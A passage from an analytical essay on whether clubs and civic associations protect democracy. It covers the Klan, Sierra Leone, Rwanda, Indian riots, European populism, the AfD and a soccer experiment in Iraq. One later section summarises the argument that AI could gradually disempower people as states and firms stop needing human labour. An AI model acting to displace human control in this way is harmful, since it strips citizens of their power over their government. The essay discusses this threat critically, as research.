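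Vote shares are also a poor way to detect a takeover of a party from within. In 1924 Stephenson pushed many anti-Klan Republicans off the party's ticket in Indiana. Republicans who then voted as usual elected Klan-backed candidates without changing the party's vote share. The Klan had supported the new governor and 11 of the 13 candidates who won seats in Congress.

Once in office, these politicians achieved little for the Klan. In 1925 the Indiana legislature considered eight bills from the Klan's program, including a ban on teachers in religious dress, aimed at nuns. It passed only one, which required students to study the Constitution. The Klan did better in Oregon, where it and the Scottish Rite Masons backed a 1922 ballot measure that required nearly all children to attend public schools. Voters approved the measure, but the US Supreme Court struck it down before it took effect.

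A lack of lynchings does not mean the Klan was harmless. According to Ang and Chinoy, scholars have linked it to hundreds of whippings and to dozens of lynchings and murders. In Rosedale, Kansas, Klansmen abducted the mayor and whipped him for failing to enforce Prohibition. Comparing counties is also the wrong way to judge the Klan's part in national decisions such as the 1924 immigration restrictions, which applied in every county.

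The sociologist Rory McVeigh takes the movement's political program more seriously in *The Rise of the Ku Klux Klan*, arguing that the middle-class people who joined had suddenly lost economic and political power as farm incomes collapsed and large industrial companies expanded. Fryer and Levitt can reply that Simmons had offered much the same ideas since 1915 with little success, until salesmen began to earn commissions around 1920. But the farm crisis began at about the same time, so the timing fits both explanations.

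In *For the Common Good?* (2002), the sociologist Jason Kaufman argues that even ordinary lodges encouraged prejudice and discouraged Americans from building public welfare programs. He went through directories for 53 American cities and, according to Harvard Magazine's *Anti-social Societies*, found that people often sorted themselves by race, religion and ethnicity. In Boston in 1900, the Odd Fellows alone had separate branches for white men, for women and for Black members. The historian Beito (2004), in a review also titled *For the Common Good?*, thinks a broadly social democratic outlook shapes Kaufman's argument.

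Kaufman's directories are good evidence of segregation, but they do not show that it made people more hostile. Americans already lived in a deeply segregated society, and Black Americans founded many of their own lodges because white ones excluded them. If Kaufman is right, though, Fryer and Levitt's description of the Klan as a social club is weaker evidence that it did little harm.

The Klan shrank from over a million members in 1924 to about 30,000 in 1930. Stephenson's conviction for the murder of Madge Oberholtzer, whom he had abducted and raped, discredited an organization that claimed to protect women. Fryer and Levitt add that Kleagles earned nothing by keeping members, so many recruits had weak ties to the Klan. Many also belonged to other lodges, which made it easier to leave. This fits Rosenblum's idea that people leave a bad group more readily when they have others to go to, although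 belonging to other lodges had not stopped them from joining the Klan.

### Chiefs and participation in Sierra Leone

In Sierra Leone, only members of families that British colonial officials recognized as ruling families may become paramount chief, the head of a chiefdom. Some chiefdoms have many such families and others only one or two. Where there are few, a chief has fewer rivals and less reason to fear that his family will lose the office. In *Chiefs*, Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2014) used this difference to study what happens when local rulers face little competition.

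In chiefdoms with fewer ruling families, people had less education and fewer possessions, children were less healthy, and fewer people worked outside farming. One likely reason is that land rights were less secure. Yet villagers there respected the chiefs' authority more and took part more in civil society organizations and public forums.

The chiefdoms with the most participation in such groups were among the worst governed. If the groups had helped villagers hold their chiefs to account, these chiefdoms should have been the best governed. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore infer that powerful chiefs had captured the groups and used them to control people.

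The evidence that chiefs captured local groups is a pattern across chiefdoms, not records of chiefs taking over particular groups, so other explanations deserve attention. People whose chief provides few services might organize to help themselves, but that would not explain why they respected him more. A chiefdom with one ruling family might be more united, which could explain the respect and the participation but not the poor schooling and health. Capture accounts for the respect, the participation and the poor schooling and health, as does the related possibility that villagers who depend on a chief for land attend his meetings and tell interviewers they respect him. Records of who called the meetings and chose the officers would help show how independent the groups were.

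The comparison also assumes that the number of ruling families does not reflect older differences between chiefdoms. If the British recognized fewer families in places that were already poorer, competition among chiefs would not explain all of the difference in education and health.

This is a kind of takeover by people who already hold power, and it resembles what the Nazis did to German clubs after January 1933 more than what they did before. Putnam could accept the result, since he expected no benefits from groups that depend on a patron. But a researcher who only counted memberships would rate these chiefdoms as the most civic in the country. The V-Dem ratings avoid this mistake in principle, because they take state control into account.

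### Compulsory meetings in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Rwandan soldiers, militias and civilians killed an estimated 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. About 430,000 civilians took part in the violence, according to the University of Navarra's summary of a talk by the economist Evelina Bonnier. In the years before, the government had required people to gather every Saturday for *umuganda*, which combined unpaid work on community projects such as roads with political meetings. Officials used these gatherings to spread propaganda.

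Umuganda was compulsory, so the groups that met on Saturdays were not voluntary associations like German choirs or American lodges. Members could not leave if they disliked what they heard. The case is therefore evidence about the effects of regular meetings under state control, but not about how people use their own clubs.

Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2020), in *Preparing for genocide*, estimated the effect of the meetings by using rain. The reasoning is as follows:

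1. Heavy rain on a Saturday makes it harder to hold a meeting or work outdoors, so places with more rainy Saturdays had less umuganda.
2. Wet and dry places differ in many ways, such as their harvests. But rain does not follow the days of the week, so among places with similar rainfall overall, it is largely luck whether more of it falls on Saturdays.
3. If the meetings prepared people for violence, fewer civilians should have taken part in the genocide where more Saturdays had been rainy.

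Saturday rainfall is much closer to random assignment than anything available for Weimar Germany. In an earlier version of *Preparing for Genocide*, one additional rainy Saturday reduced civilian participation by 5 percent. If that held nationwide, one more rainy Saturday everywhere would have meant about 21,000 fewer participants. Canceling a meeting probably had a larger effect than a rainy Saturday, because some meetings must have gone ahead in the rain.

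The estimate would be biased if Saturday rain affected violence other than through umuganda attendance. Rain could also have kept people from markets, bars or party rallies, and the estimate would then include the effect of those gatherings. The results passed several indirect tests for such problems.

The meetings were also only one cause of the killing. Research by Thorsten Rogall, one of Bonnier's co-authors, suggests that the arrival of militias drew many civilians into it. According to the American Economic Association, most roads were dirt, so militiamen had trouble reaching places where it rained heavily during the genocide, and fewer civilians there became killers. A village where umuganda had prepared people for violence might still have stayed calm if nobody had come to start it.

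If the message at the meetings mattered as well as the gathering, the meetings should have done less harm where local officials opposed the violence. The case of Butare, a southern prefecture, suggests that officials could make a difference. Its prefect, a Tutsi from an opposition party, held off large-scale killing for nearly two weeks in April 1994, until the government dismissed him. But Butare also had an unusually large Tutsi population, and one prefecture is too little evidence to tell whether umuganda itself had a different effect under another party.

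Better evidence on the role of the message comes from a later period. *Dictating Development* uses Saturday rain to study compulsory community meetings where Rwandan officials promoted contraception and mosquito nets, both then unpopular. Saturday rain made no difference until the government began to reward local leaders for results. After that, a rainy Saturday reduced the chance that people adopted contraception that month by 18 percent and the chance that they acquired a bed net by 10 percent. The same kind of meeting could thus be used to promote public health or to organize mass murder, depending on what those in charge wanted.

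### Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities

The most influential case for bridging associations comes from India. *Ethnic Conflict and Civil Society* (Varshney 2001) examines why some Indian cities have repeated riots between Hindus and Muslims while others have almost none. Varshney and a colleague searched the *Times of India* for every reported riot from 1950 to 1995. About 7,200 people died in these riots, fewer than 4 percent of them in villages, where most Indians lived. Eight cities with 18 percent of the urban population accounted for nearly half of all deaths.

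He then chose three violent cities and matched each with a peaceful one that had a similar share of Muslims. The pairs were Aligarh and Calicut, Hyderabad and Lucknow, and Ahmedabad and Surat. In each city, his team surveyed 100 to 140 households and interviewed 20 to 25 local leaders.

Aligarh, in the north, and Calicut, in the south, were both between 36 and 38 percent Muslim. Around 1990, Hindu nationalists were campaigning to replace a mosque in Ayodhya with a temple, and tension rose in both cities. In Aligarh, newspapers falsely reported that Muslim hospital staff were murdering Hindu patients, and about 70 people died in the violence. In Calicut, a rumor spread that someone had thrown pigs into mosques. Committees of Hindus and Muslims worked with the press and local officials to quash it, and there was no riot.

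The survey found large differences in everyday contact between Hindus and Muslims.

| | Calicut | Aligarh |
|---|---|---|
| **Often eat together** | 83% | 54% |
| **Children play together** | 90% | 42% |
| **Families visit each other** | 84% | 60% |

Calicut also had far more associations with both Hindu and Muslim members than Aligarh did. Of 26 registered trade associations, 11 had officers from more than one religion. About 10,000 porters worked in the city, roughly 60 percent Hindu and 40 percent Muslim, and most belonged to mixed unions. Many Muslim workers voted for a Muslim party but still joined these unions because they wanted better pay. In Aligarh, unions hardly existed, and the traders' association had split in the 1980s over whether to support a political party.

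Varshney thinks such associations matter more in cities than friendship between neighbors does. The number of pairs of people in a place is

K = N(N − 1)/2,

where N is the number of inhabitants. A village of 1,000 people has about 500,000 pairs, while a city of 700,000, the size of Calicut, has about 245 billion. Nobody can know more than a tiny fraction of the people in such a city, but a few officers of a mixed trade association can reach thousands of members quickly. Members also have something to lose. If Hindu and Muslim merchants give each other credit without written contracts, as some did in Calicut, a riot could ruin both.

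This gives politicians a reason to keep the peace. The local leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the main Hindu nationalist party, told Varshney that conflict between Hindus and Muslims would win the party votes in Calicut. But he feared that voters would punish the BJP if they blamed it for starting the conflict.

### Does peace produce the associations?

Critics can argue that the causation runs the other way, because people join mixed clubs and visit neighbors of another religion when it is safe to do so, and stop after a riot. Some of Varshney's own evidence supports this. Elderly residents of Aligarh remembered much more mixed neighborhoods in the 1930s and 1940s, before violence drove many families to live among people of their own religion. His survey took place after decades of riots, which may partly explain the low figures for Aligarh.

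Varshney answers with the case of Surat, which had gone nearly 70 years without a riot when Hindu nationalists destroyed the Ayodhya mosque in December 1992. In the violence that followed, 192 people died in the city, all in shantytowns full of recent migrants. Nobody died in the old city, where Hindus and Muslims had long belonged to the same business associations and quickly formed neighborhood watch committees. The associations existed before the riot, so the old city's calm in 1992 cannot have created them.

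But seventy years of earlier peace may have helped the mixed associations last. The shantytowns were also poorer, and most of their residents were newcomers who worked very long hours. Any of these conditions could have made violence more likely there, even if associations in the two areas had been equally mixed. Surat therefore makes it more plausible that mixed associations limit violence once a crisis begins, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in violence between the two areas they explain.

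Over a longer period, Varshney himself treats politics as the main factor. Many of the associations date from the 1920s to the 1940s, when Mohandas Gandhi's independence movement tried to unite Hindus and Muslims. Its organizers struggled to build mixed organizations in towns where Hindus and Muslims were already political rivals, and had more success where local politics centered on something else, such as caste. Some cities may therefore have had both less violence and more mixed associations because they were less divided to begin with. Experiments that randomly assign contact between groups can avoid this problem, though usually on a much smaller scale than a city.

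Six cities are also too few to separate the effect of associations from the effects of other differences between the cities. Calicut is in Kerala, which has the highest literacy rate in India and strong left-wing parties. In the survey there, 95 percent of both Hindus and Muslims read newspapers. Fewer than 30 percent of Muslims in Aligarh did, which made it harder for them to check rumors.

In a review of Varshney's *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life*, Janmohamed (2004) complained that the index has only three references to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist volunteer organization whose members meet regularly in local branches for exercise and political instruction. The RSS is itself a large part of Indian associational life, so a full account would have to explain how its branches affected the cities Varshney studied.

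Mixed associations may also be of little use when people in government want violence. Varshney limits his argument to riots and says that a state determined to organize a pogrom could overwhelm such associations. In Gujarat in 2002, when mobs killed more than a thousand people, most of them Muslims, killing was most likely where the BJP faced the closest electoral competition. Police chiefs in districts with severe violence were more likely to win promotion.

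Mixed associations are not always necessary for peace either. Varshney points out that many cities in the American South avoided the race riots of the 1960s even though Black and white people there had few organizations in common. He suggests that Black churches and other bonding associations, which draw their members from one community, may have kept the peace by restraining those members.

Even with these doubts, Varshney's cities are better evidence for bridging ties than the Weimar research, because he looked at whether associations included both sides of the conflict that led to violence. The German finding that the Nazi Party also grew faster where there were more bridging clubs does not contradict him, since that study had no data on who belonged to the clubs. A porters' union in Calicut gave Hindus and Muslims a shared interest in preventing a riot, whereas a German gymnastics club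 of shopkeepers and clerks, with no socialist members, gave nobody a similar reason to protect socialists.

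## Surveys and voting data from present-day democracies

Voting for a radical-right or populist party is a brief, private act, whereas anti-democratic mobilization requires recruiting and organizing people to end free elections or equal rights. Many of these parties also accept democratic rules. The Swiss People's Party, which opposes immigration and closer ties with the European Union, has sat in the Swiss government for decades. Other parties' commitment to democratic rules is more disputed. In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the Alternative for Germany (AfD) as a confirmed right-wing extremist organization, and the party challenged the decision in court.

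Voting data can show whether people with ties to associations are less receptive to anti-democratic parties, but they show much less about whether clubs provide a movement with members and organizers. In Weimar Germany, clubs were more strongly linked to Nazi Party membership than to Nazi votes, and the link was strongest while the party was small. Parties large enough to appear in national surveys are usually past that stage.

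### Europeans who volunteer

The largest European study finds that people active in associations vote less for populists. In *Populism and Civil Society*, Boeri, Mishra and colleagues (2021) analyzed European Social Survey responses from more than 60,000 people in 17 countries between 2002 and 2016. They classified 29 parties as populist, based on experts' ratings of the parties' positions. People active in associations were 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points less likely to have voted for one of these parties, with a main estimate of 2.5 points. Populists won 10 to 15 percent of the vote in most of these countries, so the main estimate equals about a sixth to a quarter of their support.

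The survey asked people whether they had worked in an organization or association in the past year to improve things or keep them from going wrong, and about 22 percent said they had. It did not ask whether they belonged to a club. The 22 percent would include a parent who campaigned for a new playground but probably not most people who only sing in a choir or play soccer. The result is therefore better evidence about civic volunteers than about ordinary club members.

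Trade union membership made no clear difference in any year except 2014. Boeri and colleagues add that unions helped Juan Perón consolidate a populist regime in Argentina.

Volunteers may also differ from other people in ways that affect their vote. The researchers controlled for age, sex, income and education, and the link between volunteering and vote choice remained when they added trust in institutions, views on immigration and right-wing ideology. With all these controls, unmeasured causes would have to be 1.1 times as strong as the measured ones to explain away the link, but in most versions of the test much weaker ones would be enough. For example, a person who thinks politics can solve problems may be more likely both to volunteer and to vote for an established party, and no survey question fully captures that outlook.

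Other researchers have found weaker links. According to Langenkamp (2022), Jens Rydgren's 2009 study of Western Europe found that social relations helped only marginally to predict right-wing voting. Rydgren used data from the early 2000s, and Boeri and colleagues found no significant link in their 2004 data. Their estimates were larger after the 2008 financial crisis, but they could not establish statistically that the link had changed.

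Lüken, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues (2025) had far more detailed information on social ties. In *Population-Scale Network Embeddings Expose Educational Divides in Network Structure*, they tried to predict who had voted for right-wing populists in 2023, using official records that connect all 17.4 million residents of the Netherlands to their neighbors, colleagues, relatives and classmates. Adding a person's place in this network improved the predictions only slightly once they had accounted for education, trust in government and similar characteristics. But the records do not include clubs, and two people who work for the same company may never have spoken.

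### Club members and their neighbors in Belgium

In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, the Vlaams Blok campaigned against immigration and for Flemish independence. Coffé, Heyndels and Vermeir (*Fertile grounds for extreme right-wing parties*, 2007) studied the municipal elections of October 2000. The party did not run everywhere, so the researchers estimated separately where it chose to run and how well it could do. It did particularly well in municipalities with a small network of social organizations. It also did better where incomes were high and where people of Turkish or North African nationality lived.

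Comparing municipalities does not show how club members voted. Members might have supported the Vlaams Blok as often as their neighbors did, in towns where the party was weak for some other reason. Putnam thought the trust members learn spreads to the rest of the community, so clubs might also have affected people who never joined one.

In *Does Associational Membership Affect Extreme Right Voting and Anti-Immigrant Attitudes?*, David, Pilet and Van Hamme tested both possibilities with surveys taken after the Belgian elections of 1999 and 2003. They found no significant link between voting for the extreme right and either belonging to an association or living in an area where many people did. They covered all of Belgium and compared cantons, which can contain several municipalities, so their result does not directly contradict the one for Flanders. They also found that rural Belgians were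 much less likely to vote for the extreme right. If rural areas have more clubs for their size, researchers could easily credit the clubs with an effect that comes from something else about rural life.

The type of association mattered more. Belgium's socialists, Catholics and liberals had long had their own unions, youth groups and health insurers, much like the political camps of Weimar Germany. Members of associations tied to one of these camps were less likely to vote for the extreme right, while members of leisure clubs were not. This resembles the resistance of German Catholics and socialists to the Nazis. But David and colleagues point out that someone who joins a socialist association has often already decided how to vote. Members of the Catholic trade union, however, were more likely than others to vote for the extreme right, as were regular churchgoers.

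### Trump's vote and Trump's gains

Two studies of the 2016 US presidential election reached opposite conclusions from nearly the same data on associations. Giuliano and Wacziarg (2020), in *Who Voted for Trump?*, found that Donald Trump won a smaller share of the vote in counties with more social capital. Rodríguez-Pose, Lee and Lipp (2020), in *Golfing with Trump*, found that the Republican share grew more in such counties.

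Both studies used an index that combines the number of associations per person with the number of nonprofit organizations, voter turnout and the share of households that answered the census. Giuliano and Wacziarg got the same results when they used only the count of associations, so turnout and census response do not explain their finding. But that count includes golf courses, bowling alleys and fitness centers, many of which are businesses, so it only roughly measures how many voluntary organizations a county has.

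Giuliano and Wacziarg compared counties within the same state, accounting for differences in income, education, race and unemployment. In counties with one standard deviation more social capital, Trump's vote share was 0.09 standard deviations lower in the Republican primaries and 0.06 standard deviations lower in the general election. Education's link to his general election share was about four times as strong. In two surveys, people in counties with more social capital also liked Trump somewhat less, even among respondents with similar education, income and religious habits. The researchers did not know whether these respondents belonged to associations.

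They used social capital in neighboring counties as an instrument to deal with hidden causes, and the estimated effect was larger. But neighboring counties often share an economy, a religious history and local media, so social capital in one may be linked to the vote in another in ways other than through the second county's own social capital.

Rodríguez-Pose and colleagues instead measured the change in the Republican vote share from Romney in 2012 to Trump in 2016. Across 3,077 counties, each additional point on the index was associated with a swing to Trump about 0.2 percentage points larger, after accounting for income, education, race and long-term job losses. The association was statistically significant but very small.

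Both findings can be true, as these invented figures show:

| Illustration: Republican share | Romney, 2012 | Trump, 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **County with many associations** | 50% | 54% | +4 points |
| **County with few associations** | 57% | 58% | +1 point |

Trump wins a smaller share of the vote in the county with many associations, but he improves more on Romney's share there. Trump's share includes lifelong Republicans who would have supported almost any candidate of their party, so the change from Romney is probably a better guide to his own appeal. But that change also depends on Romney's popularity, which was unusually high in some places.

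Rodríguez-Pose and colleagues think that social capital helped turn economic decline into votes for Trump. In their account, residents of a close community that is losing jobs and people feel one another's losses as their own, and resentment spreads through local networks. If so, job losses should have moved voters toward Trump more strongly where social capital was high. They found no significant difference, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Their data support the claim that Trump gained in declining counties much better than the claim that social capital increased the effect of decline on the vote.

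*Democracy in Hard Times*, which compares regions in several countries, reports a pattern that fits Putnam better. Higher unemployment went with more support for the far right, but this link was weaker where social capital was high. Social capital had no significant link with far-right support by itself, so a study that looked only at its average effect would miss this pattern. Associations may therefore help mainly when people lose their jobs, perhaps because members support one another or hear about jobs.

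Combining all kinds of social capital into one measure can also hide opposite effects. *Social Capital and Voting Behaviour in the United States* reports that Trump gained more support in 2016 and 2020 in counties with more bonding social capital, and less in counties with more bridging social capital. Putnam would have expected this, although in Weimar Germany the Nazi Party recruited faster where there were more clubs of either type.

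### Attachment to a place and the loss of meeting places

Researchers disagree partly because they use "social capital" to mean both club membership and community cohesion. In a 2011 study of Swiss communes, the country's smallest political units, Jennifer Fitzgerald and Duncan Lawrence linked local cohesion to greater support for the Swiss People's Party. In *Close to Home* (2018), Fitzgerald extends the argument to other countries and argues that radical-right parties do better where and when localities are especially important in politics. Fitzgerald's 2020 essay also draws on fieldwork in rural France.

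Radical-right parties promise to protect a familiar community from outsiders, so they may appeal to people who are attached to where they live, even if those people belong to few or no clubs. A farmer may be deeply attached to his village without joining anything, while a newcomer may join three clubs and have no strong feelings about the place. A survey that measured only memberships would classify the farmer as isolated and miss the attachment that may draw him to these parties.

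*Drinking Alone*, a study of pub closures in Britain, argues that people feel isolated and fear for their status when local gathering places disappear, and that this moves some of them toward the radical right. If so, a town that has just lost half its pubs could be more receptive to a radical-right party than a town that never had many. The argument resembles Heilbronner and Schmidt's account of the "deserted regulars' table" in the Black Forest. It is a reason to keep existing meeting places open, but it does not establish whether new ones would win back people who have already changed their vote.

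### The AfD and German clubs

Germany again provides the most direct evidence that a party has tried to use clubs. The AfD began in 2013 as an anti-euro party and has since moved much further to the right. In a strategy paper for the 2017 election, later leaked, its federal board wrote that the party should "anchor the AfD in the middle of society." The board proposed tracking which members volunteered in associations. Members were to join clubs, or use their existing memberships, "discreetly but consciously" for the party, and so approach voters like "a fish in water."

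Popescu and Jugl (2024), in *Civic associations, populism, and (un-)civic behavior*, quote this AfD paper as evidence of infiltration. They use the word broadly, to include both activists who join a club for the party's sake and longtime members who speak up for the party. The quoted passages describe making contacts and vouching for the party more than a plan to win control of boards, as the Nazis did in the farmers' league. Other parties also want their members to be active in local clubs, but the instruction to be discreet is unusual and suggests that the AfD expected an open approach to meet resistance.

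Popescu and Jugl's main statistical evidence comes from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. They took the number of clubs in each county from a 2008 count of 553,394 registered associations, made before the AfD existed, and used mobile phone data to measure weekly movement in 389 counties during 2020. They then compared how movement changed in counties with above-average and below-average club density after the lockdown began in mid-March. Until then, the two groups had followed similar trends.

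| Where there were more of these associations | Movement during lockdown | AfD gains, 2013–17 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bridging:** sports, nature and culture clubs | 5.7 points higher | Larger |
| **Bonding:** political, economic, welfare and interest groups | 2.4 points lower | Smaller |

Bridging clubs thus look worse than bonding ones, the reverse of the American result. The contradiction is partly due to how the associations are labeled. Popescu and Jugl classify associations with a political or social purpose as bonding, and they think most of these were close to mainstream parties. Sports clubs seldom have such ties, so their members may be easier for a new party to reach. This agrees with the Belgian finding on associations tied to a political camp.

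However, movement during a lockdown is a poor measure of hostility to democracy. People who live in the country or cannot work from home have good reasons to travel. After Popescu and Jugl accounted for population density, types of work and other differences, the gap was still 5.2 points, but this calculation covered only 211 counties. They also found no extra visits to parks, so club members were not simply exercising outdoors.

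The AfD can account for only a small part of the gap. The researchers estimate that the party's gains between 2013 and 2017 explain 17 to 25 percent of the link between bridging clubs and movement. In addition, the gap opened in March 2020, when AfD politicians were still calling for stricter measures. Popescu and Jugl reply that distrust of the government had spread through clubs before the pandemic. That is possible, but it makes the party's role harder to test.

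Their comparison of clubs and AfD votes is simpler still, and doesn't account for other differences between counties. In 2013 the party did about equally well in counties with many and few bridging clubs, but by 2017 it was doing better where there were more. This timing fits their account. However, the AfD also changed greatly in those years, after more than a million refugees and other migrants arrived, and its new message may have appealed most in places that happen to have many sports clubs.

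Survey data from 2010 show that members of German sports clubs were about as likely as other people to think there were sometimes good reasons to break the law. By 2016 they were more likely to think so, and active members were more likely than those who rarely took part. Popescu and Jugl infer that members influenced one another, but they accept that clubs may also have attracted people who already held this view. The view is not in itself anti-democratic, since a climate protester who blocks a road would share it.

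### How clubs have responded

Popescu and Jugl also interviewed eight representatives of national and regional federations of sports and nature clubs. None identified a particular club that the AfD or another group had infiltrated, but they described racist remarks at matches and on outings. One recalled a youth coach who used a sports club's group chat to spread conspiracy theories about masks and vaccines. Several said that groups more extreme than the AfD were also trying to gain influence.

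Most of the federations had developed programs that teach local club instructors to recognize and respond to such attempts. In 2015, the sports association of Thuringia, a state in eastern Germany, warned in a brochure that right-wing extremists were becoming coaches, referees, board members and sponsors to gain acceptance. But a representative from the Saarland said many clubs considered the problem marginal and not urgent. Another, from Lower Saxony, compared a club to a family party at which an aunt makes racist comments and everyone stays silent. Members who have known and respected one another for decades do not want to spoil the evening with an argument.

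The law adds to this reluctance, because German clubs must remain politically neutral to keep their nonprofit status and its tax benefits. They may still act against racist behavior, but several representatives said that clubs often misunderstand the rule and think they must stay out of such disputes.

Some clubs have gone further than training. Around the start of 2018, Peter Fischer, the president of the soccer club Eintracht Frankfurt, said nobody who voted for the AfD could be a member. The party's leaders in Hesse filed a criminal complaint against him. Excluding a party's voters denies its recruiters an audience, but it also removes those voters from a place where they would meet people who disagree with them. If Rosenblum is right that people who leave extreme groups need somewhere else to go, clubs should discipline members for what they do in the club, not for how they vote.

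### Following AfD members into office

Better evidence on infiltration requires knowing which clubs AfD members run and when they took over. Hermes (2026), in *From Sports Clubs to Ballot Boxes*, has built a dataset that links AfD candidates and members to leadership positions in more than 480,000 German associations between 2013 and 2025. Hermes argues that when far-right politicians run a sports club, a cultural society or a church council, their views come to seem normal and supporting them carries less stigma. The dataset lets researchers study this vouching mechanism on a larger scale than historians of Weimar Germany could.

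The design works as follows:

1. Find the date on which an AfD candidate or member took office in an association.
2. Measure how AfD votes, far-right attitudes and hate crimes changed in the area after that date.
3. Compare these changes with those over the same period in areas where no such person had yet taken office.
4. Attribute the difference to the new officeholder, provided that the areas had been developing in the same way beforehand.

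The Weimar research had no dates of this kind. The comparison also avoids treating every club in a district as equally useful to the party. Its main difficulty is that an AfD member may win office because the party is already gaining support among his neighbors. A rise in the party's vote before he took office would suggest this.

The dates could also help distinguish takeover from vouching, which matters for how clubs respond. Training clubs to spot infiltrators would do little about a chairman who ran the club for 15 years before becoming an AfD candidate, since the members know him and have repeatedly elected him. The dataset would miss officers who sympathize with the AfD without joining it or running for office, so it may understate the party's presence on boards.

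### Whether active citizens are more democratic

If taking part in public life teaches democratic values, active people should be less willing than others to accept a dictator. Torreblanca and Melnick (2026) tested this in *Democratic Participation without Democrats*, using surveys of 551,763 people in 109 countries. They compared people who tolerated military rule, coups or a leader who ignores parliament with people who did not, looking at whether people in each group attended community meetings, protested, signed petitions or contacted officials.

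They found no consistent sign that democrats were more active. In several regions, people who tolerated undemocratic rule took part more often:

| Region | Attitude | Activity | Difference | Average for the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Africa** | Supports military rule | Protest | +3.2 points | 34% |
| **Asia** | Accepts military rule | Protest | +4.4 points | 10% |
| **Asia** | Prefers a strong leader without parliament | Protest | +5.6 points | 10% |
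| **Europe** | Accepts army rule | Boycott | +2.2 points | 9% |

In the United States and Canada, by contrast, people with undemocratic attitudes were less active or about equally active. They were also less active in 17 of 20 Latin American countries, although the paper's introduction reports the opposite pattern for the region. The pattern did not depend on how democratic a country was. The countries where democrats were clearly more active included Uruguay, a stable democracy, and Haiti, which has had long periods of dictatorship and disorder.

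The way the researchers grouped answers may exaggerate how active people with undemocratic views are. In the African and Asian surveys, everyone who did not endorse military rule counts as rejecting it, apparently including people who had no opinion. Such people probably follow politics less and protest less, so including them would make the democratic group look more passive than it is. The European figures should also be treated with caution, because a surprisingly high share of respondents, 39 percent, count as accepting army rule.

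These activities also differ from belonging to an association, most clearly in the case of protests and boycotts. People may join those because they are angry with their government, and angry people may also be more willing to see the army remove it. People join choirs and sports clubs for other reasons. Torreblanca and Melnick's results therefore do not contradict Boeri and colleagues' finding that volunteers in Europe vote less for populists.

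These findings count against using participation as a measure of support for democracy. A town where many people attend meetings and sign petitions may have unusually many convinced democrats, or just unusually many people with strong opinions. Torreblanca and Melnick do not claim that people who tolerate military rule use their activity to bring it about. But if such people are as active as their neighbors, a program that draws more residents into public life will give both groups practice in organizing.

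## What happens when associations are built on purpose

The choirs, lodges and sports clubs in the earlier evidence mostly developed over decades, and hardly anyone founded them to protect democracy. Whether new associations could protect it matters to people who worry about democratic decline, including researchers who expect AI to weaken ordinary people's hold over their governments. There is much less evidence on creating associations than on existing ones. The most useful evidence comes from a randomized soccer league in Iraq and from Hungary, where two rival politicians each asked supporters to form thousands of local groups.

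### The argument from AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their society even if no AI system ever seized power. In their view, economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The people in charge also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to take some account of what those people want. The argument then runs as follows:

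1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. Firms and governments that refuse to use it fall behind their competitors.
2. Wages shrink, so people spend less and pay less tax. The state comes to live on revenue from AI, much as some oil states live on oil and can afford to neglect their citizens.
3. AI takes over much of policing, administration and defense, which leaves fewer officials who could refuse an order.
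4. Companies and governments use their growing power to shape laws and public opinion, so voters find it harder to change course.

Each step follows from ordinary competition, so nobody has to plan any of this. People might still vote and live comfortably while their wishes counted for less and less.

The argument is a forecast, and it depends on how completely AI replaces human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The comparison with oil states is also limited. Norway has remained a stable democracy with strong associations since it found oil in 1969, but it still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it does not show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

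*Gradual Disempowerment* barely discusses associations. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage and protests to become less effective. They briefly mention "tools for collective cooperation and bargaining" as a remedy, but do not discuss clubs. They also expect AI companions to fill some of the roles that friends and colleagues fill now, which could leave people with less reason to join a club.

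Later papers have mostly emphasized other things. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) places the main danger in policymaking, where institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and remove it. *Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to associations by examining whether users of a technology can act together. In one of its cases, ad blocking, communities of users maintained shared lists of advertisements, and until about 2011 any browser extension could cancel a web page's requests to load them. Google later limited what Chrome extensions could do, and these communities lost much of their influence. The paper concludes that individual outcomes and organized collective capacity "move independently", so a technology may serve people well while they lose the ability to change it together.

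### What associations could still do

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, associations would lose the influence that depends on others needing their members' work or money, but would keep their other influence.

| What organized people can do | What gives it force | If AI replaces most human work |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike** | Employers need their labor | Loses most of its force |
| **Refuse orders** | The state needs soldiers and officials | Loses force wherever AI does these jobs |
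| **Boycott** | Companies want their money | Weakens as wages shrink |
| **Protest** | Publicity, disruption and doubt about whether the police will act | Keeps the publicity but loses some of the rest |
| **Vote together** | Officials count the votes and accept the result | Survives as long as officials do so |
| **Share information** | Members trust one another | Survives, though false information may be harder to detect |
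| **Help one another** | Members have time and some resources | Survives, with more time but perhaps less money |

In an early example of organized workers losing leverage, Germany's Social Democrats called no general strike in July 1932, partly because of mass unemployment.

AI could weaken the protection that associations give democracy while leaving them just as useful to extremists, which limits what we can learn from the past. Democracies with an active civil society have broken down less often, perhaps because strikes, protests and lost elections deter people from seizing power. If AI meant that strikes no longer worried anyone, associations would probably protect democracy less. But the Nazi Party's recruiters relied on friendship and reputation, which do not depend on anyone's labor.

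### A mixed soccer league in Iraq

Putnam and others have placed most hope in bridging associations. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, tested one with a randomized experiment. When the Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, about 100,000 Christians fled to Iraqi Kurdistan, and many believed that their Muslim neighbors had been complicit. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams in two northern cities for two-month soccer leagues and randomly assigned each team either Muslim or Christian extra players. Mousa could therefore attribute later differences between the two groups of teams to having Muslim teammates.

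| What Christian players did | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| **Trained with Muslims every week, six months later** | +49 points |
| **Voted for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize** | +26 points |
| **Agreed to join a mixed team next season** | +13 points |
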